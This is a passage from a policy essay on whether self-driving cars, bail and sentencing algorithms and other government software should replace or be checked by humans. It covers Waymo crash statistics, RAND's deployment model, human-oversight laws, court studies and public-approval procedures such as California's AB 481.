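Outsiders can check most of this work because Waymo published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, including the federal report number for each crash. In a post about an earlier update, Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, who praises the methods' attention to "apples-to-apples comparisons". Waymo chose to publish this praise, so it is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be. The IIHS study is closer to such an audit.

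Neither comparison covers every place where the cars run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. A city deciding whether to admit the cars will always have to rely on results from elsewhere.

A lower rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total, either, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers and may attract people who would otherwise have taken a train. If the 82 percent figure is right, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before it caused as many injury crashes. Empty driving alone is unlikely to add that many miles. But a ride that replaces a train trip replaces no car miles, so any crash it causes adds to the total.

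### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths matter most to the public, but they are so rare that they are the hardest outcome to compare. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

Suppose that in any given mile a car has a small chance F of being in a crash that kills someone. Its chance of driving n miles without such a crash is (1 − F)ⁿ. For a very small F this is almost exactly e⁻ᶠⁿ, where e is about 2.718 and the exponent is −F × n. That chance drops to 5 percent when F × n reaches about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles with no deaths, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below

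3 ÷ n.

That limit falls to 1.09 per 100 million miles when n is about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At 25 miles an hour, 100 test cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. By June 2026 Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover it in about 16 months.

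The formula works only for a record with no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human baseline includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair count for robotaxis must too, even if a speeding driver dies by hitting a robotaxi stopped at a light.

Showing that a machine is better than people usually takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate is 20 percent below the human one would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an advantage with 95 percent confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years. Larger advantages take fewer miles to demonstrate. By similar reasoning, a fleet that cut deaths by 80 percent would have a better than 80 percent chance of demonstrating an advantage within about 580 million miles.

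The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. The American rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design. A machine that is safer than people driving today's cars may have to be compared with people driving safer cars in ten years.

In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate on the same kinds of road, they would have had 1.1. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none, so the record is hardly any evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly.

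Waymo's later data are more informative, although the company does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles to compare them. It had roughly three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, so at most about three were fatal, apart from any case for which it had not yet obtained the police report. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, that would be half as many, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

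The record so far is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes and injuries than human drivers do on the city streets where the cars have run. It also makes a lower death rate likely, because fatal crashes have much in common with those that cause serious injuries, but it doesn't yet establish one.

### Admitting a machine that is still worse

Waymo's cars had lower crash rates than human drivers in most of the places where IIHS measured them, but Woods would sometimes allow a machine that still performs worse than the person it would replace. In Woods's example, self-driving cars are 20 percent worse than human drivers but could quickly become many times better "with broad deployment". Keeping them off the road would then be a mistake, because the harm they would prevent later outweighs the extra harm they would cause now.

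The argument is easy to test with arithmetic. Suppose human drivers do 1 unit of harm a year and the machine, driving the same number of miles, would do 1.2 in its first year. If its rate then falls by 20 percent a year, it does 0.96 in the second year and 0.77 in the third. Its three-year total is 2.93, just under the human total of 3. If its rate falls by only 5 percent a year, its total doesn't drop below the human total until year 9. Woods recognizes that the time period matters and would tolerate more mistakes from a machine that should outperform people within a year than from one that needs decades.

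But this compares the machine with human drivers who keep the job forever. A government could instead wait and allow the machine on the road once it is better. The table shows the total harm after each year for a machine that improves by 20 percent a year once it is on the road.

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
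| Admit the machine now | 1.20 | 2.16 | 2.93 | 3.54 | 4.03 |
| Wait until it is better, if it improves just as fast off the road | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.73 | 3.34 | 3.83 |
| Wait until it is better, if it improves by 10 percent a year off the road | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.97 | 3.75 | 4.37 |

If the machine would improve as fast without deployment, Woods's argument fails. The city can keep human drivers for a year, admit the machine when its rate is 0.96, and avoid 0.2 units of harm with no later loss. If the machine improves by only 5 percent a year, waiting four years avoids 0.45 units. Admitting the machine early is better only if driving among the public improves it much more than simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving do. In the last row, where deployment doubles the speed of improvement, admitting it at once results in less total harm from the third year on.

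The answer therefore depends on how much faster a machine learns on the job, and estimates of that usually come from the company that wants to deploy it. Past improvement is also hard to measure. Waymo's crash rate fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, but this could be chance because the 2023 figure comes from only 16 crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that an earlier study put the crash rate of Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's predecessors, 64 percent below that of human drivers, and that a 2024 study put Waymo's 55 percent below. These results don't show a machine that started out worse than human drivers and quickly overtook them, though the studies used different methods and the cars have since moved into harder settings.

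The people harmed in the first years are also different from the people saved later, and they would have had no say in the decision. A government might still accept those harms for a large and nearly certain gain, but the case is poor for a machine that needs nine years to break even.

### RAND's model

Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, built a fuller model of the choice. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared allowing self-driving cars onto the market when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Users of the model choose assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, whether people travel more because of them, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model then calculates the deaths that follow from those assumptions. It doesn't predict any of the things users assume, as Kalra and Groves (2017) make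 clear in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040, and they save 580,000. RAND ran 500 scenarios in all. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and waiting never resulted in fewer deaths in the long term.

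The study supports a weaker claim than Woods's. Even the earliest release it compares is of a car already safer than human drivers, so the study gives a reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't show that a government should admit a machine that is still worse than the person it would replace.

Waiting did as well as early release only when the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Waymo's record makes that seem less implausible. By its own figures, the company has cut injury crashes by about 80 percent with a fleet that has driven less than one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. The comparison is imperfect, because the model is about deaths and about cars that people buy and drive anywhere, whereas Waymo runs taxis in selected parts of a few mostly warm cities. Still, Waymo seems to have learned a great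 deal from a small fleet.

The scenarios also leave out public anger. Kalra said that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, could halt the whole industry and lead to the most deaths. She thought the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the report. RAND also put an interactive version of the model online so that readers can test its assumptions.

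### What one number leaves out of bail

Comparing a bail program with a judge is harder than comparing a self-driving car with a human driver. Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is a bad result, and somebody usually notices it whether a person or a machine was driving. People agree less about which results of a bail decision are bad, and those results are harder to notice.

The first difficulty is fairness, because no risk score can meet every reasonable definition of it. Woods takes this point from Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan but summarizes the definitions loosely, treating flagging two groups at the same rate and clearing them at the same rate as separate standards. A program that does one automatically does the other. The actual conflict is between having a score mean the same level of risk in both groups and having its mistakes fall equally on both.

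In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 defendants each. If everyone were released, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would miss court. A program labels each defendant high risk or low risk. In group A it labels 50 people high risk, and 40 of them would miss court. The high-risk label is therefore right for 80 percent of the people who get it, and the program mislabels 10 of the 50 people who would have appeared, or 20 percent.

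Suppose the county wants the same error rates in group B as in group A. The program must then label as high risk 16 of the 20 people who would miss court and 16 of the 80 who would appear. Only half of those 32 people would miss court, so "high risk" means an 80 percent chance of missing court in group A and a 50 percent chance in group B. A judge who treats the label the same way in both groups will be too hard on people in group B.

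The county could instead require the label to mean the same thing in both groups. The program might then label 15 people in group B high risk, 12 of them correctly, so the label would again be right 80 percent of the time. But the program would wrongly label only 3 of the 80 people in group B who would have appeared, or about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent in group A. Reliable people in group A would be about five times as likely to get a label that could put them in jail.

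Better software can make both problems smaller, but it can't remove them unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups miss court at the same rate. The same arithmetic applies to judges, who also sort people into those they jail and those they release, so it is no reason to prefer a judge to a program. But officials have to choose a definition of fairness before they can say which is fairer.

The second difficulty is that some of the evidence is missing. A court learns whether a defendant comes back only if it releases them. In the county whose judges jail 300 of every 1,000 defendants, 105 of the 700 they release miss court or commit another crime, a failure rate of 15 percent. Suppose the county runs a program on these past cases before any trial of the program itself, and finds that it would have released the same 700 people plus 60 of those the judges jailed. Nobody knows what those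 60 would have done. If none had failed, the program's failure rate would have been 14 percent. If all had failed, it would have been 22 percent. The county can't tell from its records whether the program is safer than the judges or much more dangerous.

Woods cites evidence that bail algorithms can keep the public as safe as judges do while jailing many fewer people. Any such estimate from past cases has to fill in the missing outcomes. The simplest way is to assume that the 60 jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judges may have jailed them for something not in the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and then the estimate makes the program look safer than it is.

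A better estimate is possible where courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 fail, while a more lenient colleague with similar cases releases 800 and 135 fail. The extra 100 releases came with 30 extra failures, which suggests that people near the line between jail and release fail about 30 percent of the time. If the program's 60 were like them, 18 would fail, and the program's failure rate would be about 16 percent. The county would have to decide whether keeping 60 people out of jail was worth 18 more missed court dates or crimes. If no judge releases people like these 60, past cases can't provide this estimate, and the county can find out only by releasing some of them.

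## Rules that keep a human in the loop

A county that can't tell whether a bail program is safer than its judges may compromise by showing the judges the program's scores and leaving the rulings to them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, traces the appeal of this compromise to an old dilemma in public offices. People want officials to treat everyone by the same rules, but also to notice when a case is unusual. The compromise is meant to provide both, with consistency coming from the program and flexibility from the person. It probably also helps legislators avoid an argument, since those who trust the program and those who trust the judges can vote for the same bill.

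Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies often appeal to rights and dignity, but rarely cite evidence that the oversight works.

### Europe's two rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to refuse automated decisions, but only those "based solely on automated processing". The right doesn't apply if a contract requires the automated decision, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

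Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank whose clerk confirms every automated refusal could argue that the article doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to sustain in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only calculated a score, and a lender then refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily.

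The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's national governments, which negotiate through the Council, seemed to drop that change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed on a position on the whole package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The old Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

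Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who builds a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

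Article 14 isn't in effect yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment delayed them until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, the National Law Review reported. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI have until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. Regulators could use the extra time to find out whether people can oversee these systems as Article 14 requires.

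### What reviewers can do

Green thinks they mostly can't, and goes through the evidence for three kinds of policy.

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 does. Green mainly objects that these rules miss most of the disputed cases, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare offices. The rules also give agencies a reason to add a person who approves everything. A right to human review after the decision helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the decision may already have hurt them. The SCHUFA ruling, which came after Green's criticism, answers part of it, but a court still has to decide how much reliance is too much.

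Another fourteen policies emphasize human discretion, leaving officials free to depart from the machine's recommendation. This works only if officials can tell when the machine is wrong. Green cites experiments in which people usually made predictions worse when they departed from an algorithm's advice. In London, police officers who checked a live facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they really were.

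A human reviewer can be much better than chance at spotting a program's mistakes and still add to them. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer reverses 60 of the 1,000. If 25 of those 60 were mistakes, the reviewer has corrected 25 decisions and spoiled 35, so the number of errors rises to 110. Picking 60 decisions at random would have caught only about 6 mistakes. If all errors are equally serious, more than half of the reversals must be right for the review to do any good, and this is harder to achieve when the program makes fewer mistakes.

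The remaining seven policies require "meaningful" oversight. None defines it, but Green finds three conditions they share. Reviewers must have the authority to overrule the machine, which judges already have. They must also understand how it works. In several experiments, however, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in another, people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its errors. Finally, reviewers must weigh everything relevant without relying on the machine. But automation bias persists even after training, and in simulated bail and sentencing decisions, a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

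Green argues that the job of overseeing a program is itself badly designed. A government usually buys a program because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the program's mistakes.

### Bail in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. If the score was low or moderate, the recommendation was to release the defendant without money bail, but judges could still demand it.

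The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail in response to risk assessments, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial both increased. By contrast, a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm making the bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people.

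Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that Kentucky judges could already see defendants' risk scores before June 2011, when the lower scores began to come with a recommendation to waive money bail. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so it should have made no difference if they cared only about predicting risk. But it raised the number of lenient decisions by about 50 percent, or 10 to 15 percentage points. These figures imply that judges had been waiving money bail in roughly 20 to 30 percent of such cases and now waived it in 30 to 45 percent, so they still rejected the recommendation more often than not.

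Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if someone they released committed a violent crime. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. The two groups were nearly alike except for the recommendation, but those who got it were 6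 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

Judges paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended diverting. The incarceration rate across all nonviolent offenders didn't change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

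Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Using the scores made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

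This complicates Green's case. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence for this reason hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk, and counting the sentence as an error assumes that only risk matters. Other departures are much harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that the judges cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A law that only preserves judges' discretion permits both merciful and prejudiced departures without distinguishing between them.

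Virginia had meant the scores to lengthen some sex offenders' sentences and shorten none, but sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically when they were lenient, which is similar to Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

### The circle in *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin mainly considered how much a judge may rely on a risk score. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares offenders with people who have similar records. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales.

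The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. He was sentenced to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, partly because the company kept its method secret, so nobody could check the scores' accuracy. A defense expert testified that the court didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state. The judge replied that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, which had only corroborated other findings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and required that the scores come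 with a list of warnings about the tool.

Green finds the court's reasoning circular. The court praised risk scores as a way to improve sentencing, but accepted their use in this case because they had not changed the sentence. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if they may not change any, there is no reason to give them to the judge.

The court's reasoning is partly defensible. It said that the score was not "determinative" because other independent factors supported the decision. That could mean merely that a score must never be the sole reason for a sentence, in which case it could still change the outcome of a close case. But the court needed some way to tell whether the score had changed the outcome, and it relied on the judge's own word. Few people can say reliably how they would have decided without information they have already seen. The law professor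 Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected a high score to still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

### Cover for the agency, blame for the clerk

Green's other main criticism is that oversight rules protect the people who choose and sell bad systems. An agency can praise its algorithm as more objective than its staff, and when critics point out the flaws, reply that the staff make the final decision. Austria's public employment service, for example, advertised the precision of a program that helps decide what support job seekers get, but also described it as a mere "second opinion".

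The person in the loop is the obvious one to blame when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined those involved. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green concedes that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

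These examples show that officials use human oversight as an excuse, but Green doesn't measure how often oversight leads a government to adopt a program that it would otherwise have rejected. The experiment by Awad and colleagues gives some support to the worry about blame, because participants blamed drivers more than their automated cars when both made mistakes.

### When a person improves the result

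The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls its hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a program estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. County staff then decide whether to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova discovered that a technical fault had made the program display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

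Green gives this study only half a sentence. It deserves more, because it concerns real decisions by experienced staff rather than guesses by volunteers. Unlike many reviewers, the staff could also form a view of the case without the score, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. A police officer comparing two blurry faces, by contrast, has little information that the machine hasn't already used.

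Experiments in other fields suggest a similar condition. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 of them, conducted from 2020 to 2023, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with a machine did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the machine, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. Machines have improved a great deal since those experiments, so if the pattern holds, adding a person now makes the result worse in more tasks.

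The division of work between people and software also matters. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk, guided by the software's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without the software. Radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and had no significant increase in false alarms. The software directed their attention to the cases where a second look was most useful, whereas most oversight rules require a person to check everything. The trial did not test the software alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

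A smaller change is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this helped and considers it worth more research, but he doubts that any design will fully solve the problem.

### Taking the person out

Woods draws a more radical conclusion. If people cancel out a machine's advantages by trusting it at the wrong moments, a government could ban the combination and choose either a person alone or a machine alone. For some tasks, Woods suggests, the safest order may be

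robot only > human only > human and robot.

Woods points to partly automated cars and to Stevenson's findings from Kentucky, and cites other researchers who see these findings as a reason to limit judges' discretion.

Woods's leading example is aviation. Airbus traditionally automated its planes more than Boeing did, but let pilots override the automation. Woods argues that this combination contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

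The crash is good evidence that people who rarely fly by hand may do it badly in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for removing pilots, because the autopilot had disconnected before they took over. Without pilots, the plane would have needed a system that could fly safely without reliable airspeed readings. It had no such system, though one may well be possible, since the pilots' emergency procedure was largely to hold a set pitch angle and engine power.

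In 2018, the crew's ability to override the software probably saved a Lion Air flight on a Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor led the software to push the plane's nose down again and again, but the crew switched off the motor that the software was using and landed safely. The next day, a different crew had the same problem on the same plane, did not switch the motor off, and crashed.

The Virginia study exposes a different problem with Woods's proposal. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), the published version, uses simulations to show that strict adherence to the recommendations would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. Whether the judges made the results worse therefore depends on how much the state values leniency toward the young. Legislators could take age out of the score, but it would then predict less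 well. If they removed the judges without deciding how much leniency young people should receive, they would unintentionally change the state's policy on young offenders.

Robodebt shows the risk of removing human checks without first counting the mistakes they catch.

Green also rejects dropping the human and relying on the machine alone. If a program needs constant correction, Green would improve it or stop using it. This is sound advice for a program that often errs, but less sound for one that is nearly always right and fails in rare, recognizable ways, as the Lion Air software did.

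People can exercise judgment over a machine without taking part in each of its decisions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing it until people have grounds to trust it. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and relies heavily on testing before deployment. American diplomats defended this approach by pointing out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike exercises little judgment.

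The choice between Woods's options should depend on a comparison that governments seldom make. A county could randomly assign bail cases to judges who see the program's score and judges who don't, and record what the program would have decided alone. Comparing the two groups would show whether the score helps judges. The program's own results would be harder to establish, because nobody would know how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But if judges with the score did no better than judges without it, the county would at least know that keeping a human in the loop had not combined the strengths of judge and program.

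## Written justification and public approval before adoption

Green argues that human reviewers can't be relied on to catch a bad algorithm's mistakes, and would move the review earlier, to when an agency decides whether to use the algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to test how people work with it and write a report justifying its choice. An elected body or the public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

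### Green's two stages

The report must first show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green thinks some uses are wrong no matter how accurate the algorithm is, and would ban police facial recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it). In other cases, whether to use an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

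Officials need discretion when they must balance conflicting goals in cases that nobody could classify in advance. For Green, an algorithm's trustworthiness depends on tests of its accuracy and fairness, on whether its data measure the outcome in question, and on whether outsiders can inspect its code and training data, not on whether people trust it. The more harm a mistake would do, the stricter the tests should be.

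| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

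A heating grant for every household below a certain income requires little discretion, because officials mostly check figures against a rule. If a program has passed open tests on past claims, Green would let it decide, perhaps with staff supervising. But if it estimated incomes as crudely as Robodebt did, it would not be trustworthy, and staff should keep deciding the claims.

Sentencing needs much more discretion, because a judge has to weigh blame, the offender's circumstances and the risk of another crime. A commercial risk score with a secret method, like the one in *Loomis*, is not trustworthy in Green's sense, so judges should decide without it. They might use an open and well-tested score if research showed that it improved their sentences, though Virginia's disappointing experience with risk scores would count against doing so.

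Much depends on how officials classify the decision. Green considers algorithms suitable for "pure prediction problems", and a company selling bail software could say that bail is one because the judge predicts whether the defendant will return to court. A public defender could reply that the judge must also decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. Green would keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions because they only follow rules fixed in advance, but this reason is weaker now that language models can take in unforeseen facts.

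If staff will use the program, the agency also has to show that they can work with it. Green proposes starting with an online experiment on laypeople, which is quick and exposes the obvious problems, and then testing the officials who would use it. The experiments do not have to be very large. Suppose caseworkers decide 80 percent of test files correctly on their own, and the agency hopes the program will raise this to 83 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, the agency needs about 2,600 decisions made with the program and 2,600 made without it. Fifty-two caseworkers could make these decisions by judging 100 files each, though the agency would want somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

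A good result in an experiment may not last. Kentucky's judges, for example, returned to their old habits. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring the program after adopting it, for instance by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group than for another.

The form of public review would depend on the level of government. A city council could discuss the report at an open meeting and vote on it. State and federal agencies could use notice and comment, which American agencies already use to write regulations. An agency announces its proposal, accepts comments from the public, and explains how the final rule takes account of them. Courts often check whether it did. But the agency makes the final choice, so the public has less power than under a council vote.

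Several of the 41 policies Green surveyed already required someone to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance. None required experiments on how people work with the algorithm, and Green found no requirement for public approval.

### Canada's impact scores

Canada's federal government already uses a version of the first stage. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about what a system does and whom it could harm, before using the system. It must also publish the results. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore can't avoid it by having a clerk sign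 each decision.

The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguishes the levels partly by how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Each level covers about a quarter of the scale and has its own list of duties. For example, a system that scores 20 percent is at level 1 and needs no peer review. At 40 percent it is at level 2, and the department must have it peer reviewed and consult at least one expert (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). At 60 percent it is at level 3, and a person must also make the final decision.

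Carrying out these duties doesn't lower a system's level. This is sensible, because otherwise a department could escape the strict rules by promising to follow them. But the duty to have a person decide is the kind of rule Green criticizes, because the score triggers it whether or not anyone has shown that the person improves the result.

The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has a reason to choose the mildest plausible answers, especially when its score is near the line between two levels. A low score means only that the system is unlikely to do serious or lasting harm, not that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

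The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper that does not state the government's official view, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. Timing matters because an assessment published after a system is in use comes too late to influence the decision to adopt it. Anyone can count the published assessments, but the count doesn't show how many departments comply unless it is compared with a full list of the systems they use.

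### New York City's task force

New York City's task force on automated decision systems failed in large part because there was no such list. In 2017 James Vacca, a council member, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of certain algorithms. The council settled for a task force, created by a January 2018 law, to recommend how the city should explain automated decisions, check them for bias and help people they had harmed. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed its members, who included city officials, academics and advocates.

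The task force could not require agencies to disclose anything, and the law let agencies withhold proprietary information. Members spent much of their time arguing about what counted as an automated decision system, since a broad definition could include ordinary spreadsheets. In the spring of 2019, two members complained to the council that the city had still not given them details of the systems it was using. The final report, published that November, offered general principles and proposed a central office to manage algorithms, but did not evaluate any particular system.

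Agencies went on using their algorithms, so they lost nothing by keeping quiet about them. Green's procedure would reverse that incentive, because an agency would have to describe a new program before using it.

### Approval by elected councils

Cambridge, Massachusetts, has applied this principle to surveillance since 2018. Under the city's ordinance, as Green describes it, a department that wants to use a surveillance technology must first give the council reports on its proposed uses, its effects and the rules that would govern it. The public can read the reports, and the council discusses them at an open meeting before it approves or rejects the request. Green offers the ordinance as a model for algorithms but doesn't say how often the council has rejected a request or required changes to one.

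The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (AB 481, 2021) set up a similar procedure for military-type police equipment, including armored vehicles, drones and remote-controlled robots. The police must post a proposed policy online at least 30 days before any public hearing. The elected body that oversees them then votes at an open meeting, and may approve the equipment only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians. Each year after that, the police must report how they used the equipment, what it cost and what complaints they received, and the elected body must vote on whether to renew its approval.

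The law also applied to equipment the police already owned. If the elected body didn't approve the equipment within 180 days of receiving the policy, the police had to stop using it. Green's procedure, by contrast, mainly covers new algorithms.

### San Francisco's police robots

In 2022 the San Francisco police had 17 robots, 12 of them working. Officers operated them by remote control, mostly to examine suspected bombs, and had never used one to attack anyone, according to Mission Local's *Killer robots to be permitted under SFPD draft policy* (2022). The department's first draft policy under AB 481 did not address using robots for lethal force. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the rules committee of the city's board of supervisors, added a sentence forbidding the police to use robots for force against any person. A week later the police crossed out his sentence and added text allowing them to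 use robots for deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other kind of force would do.

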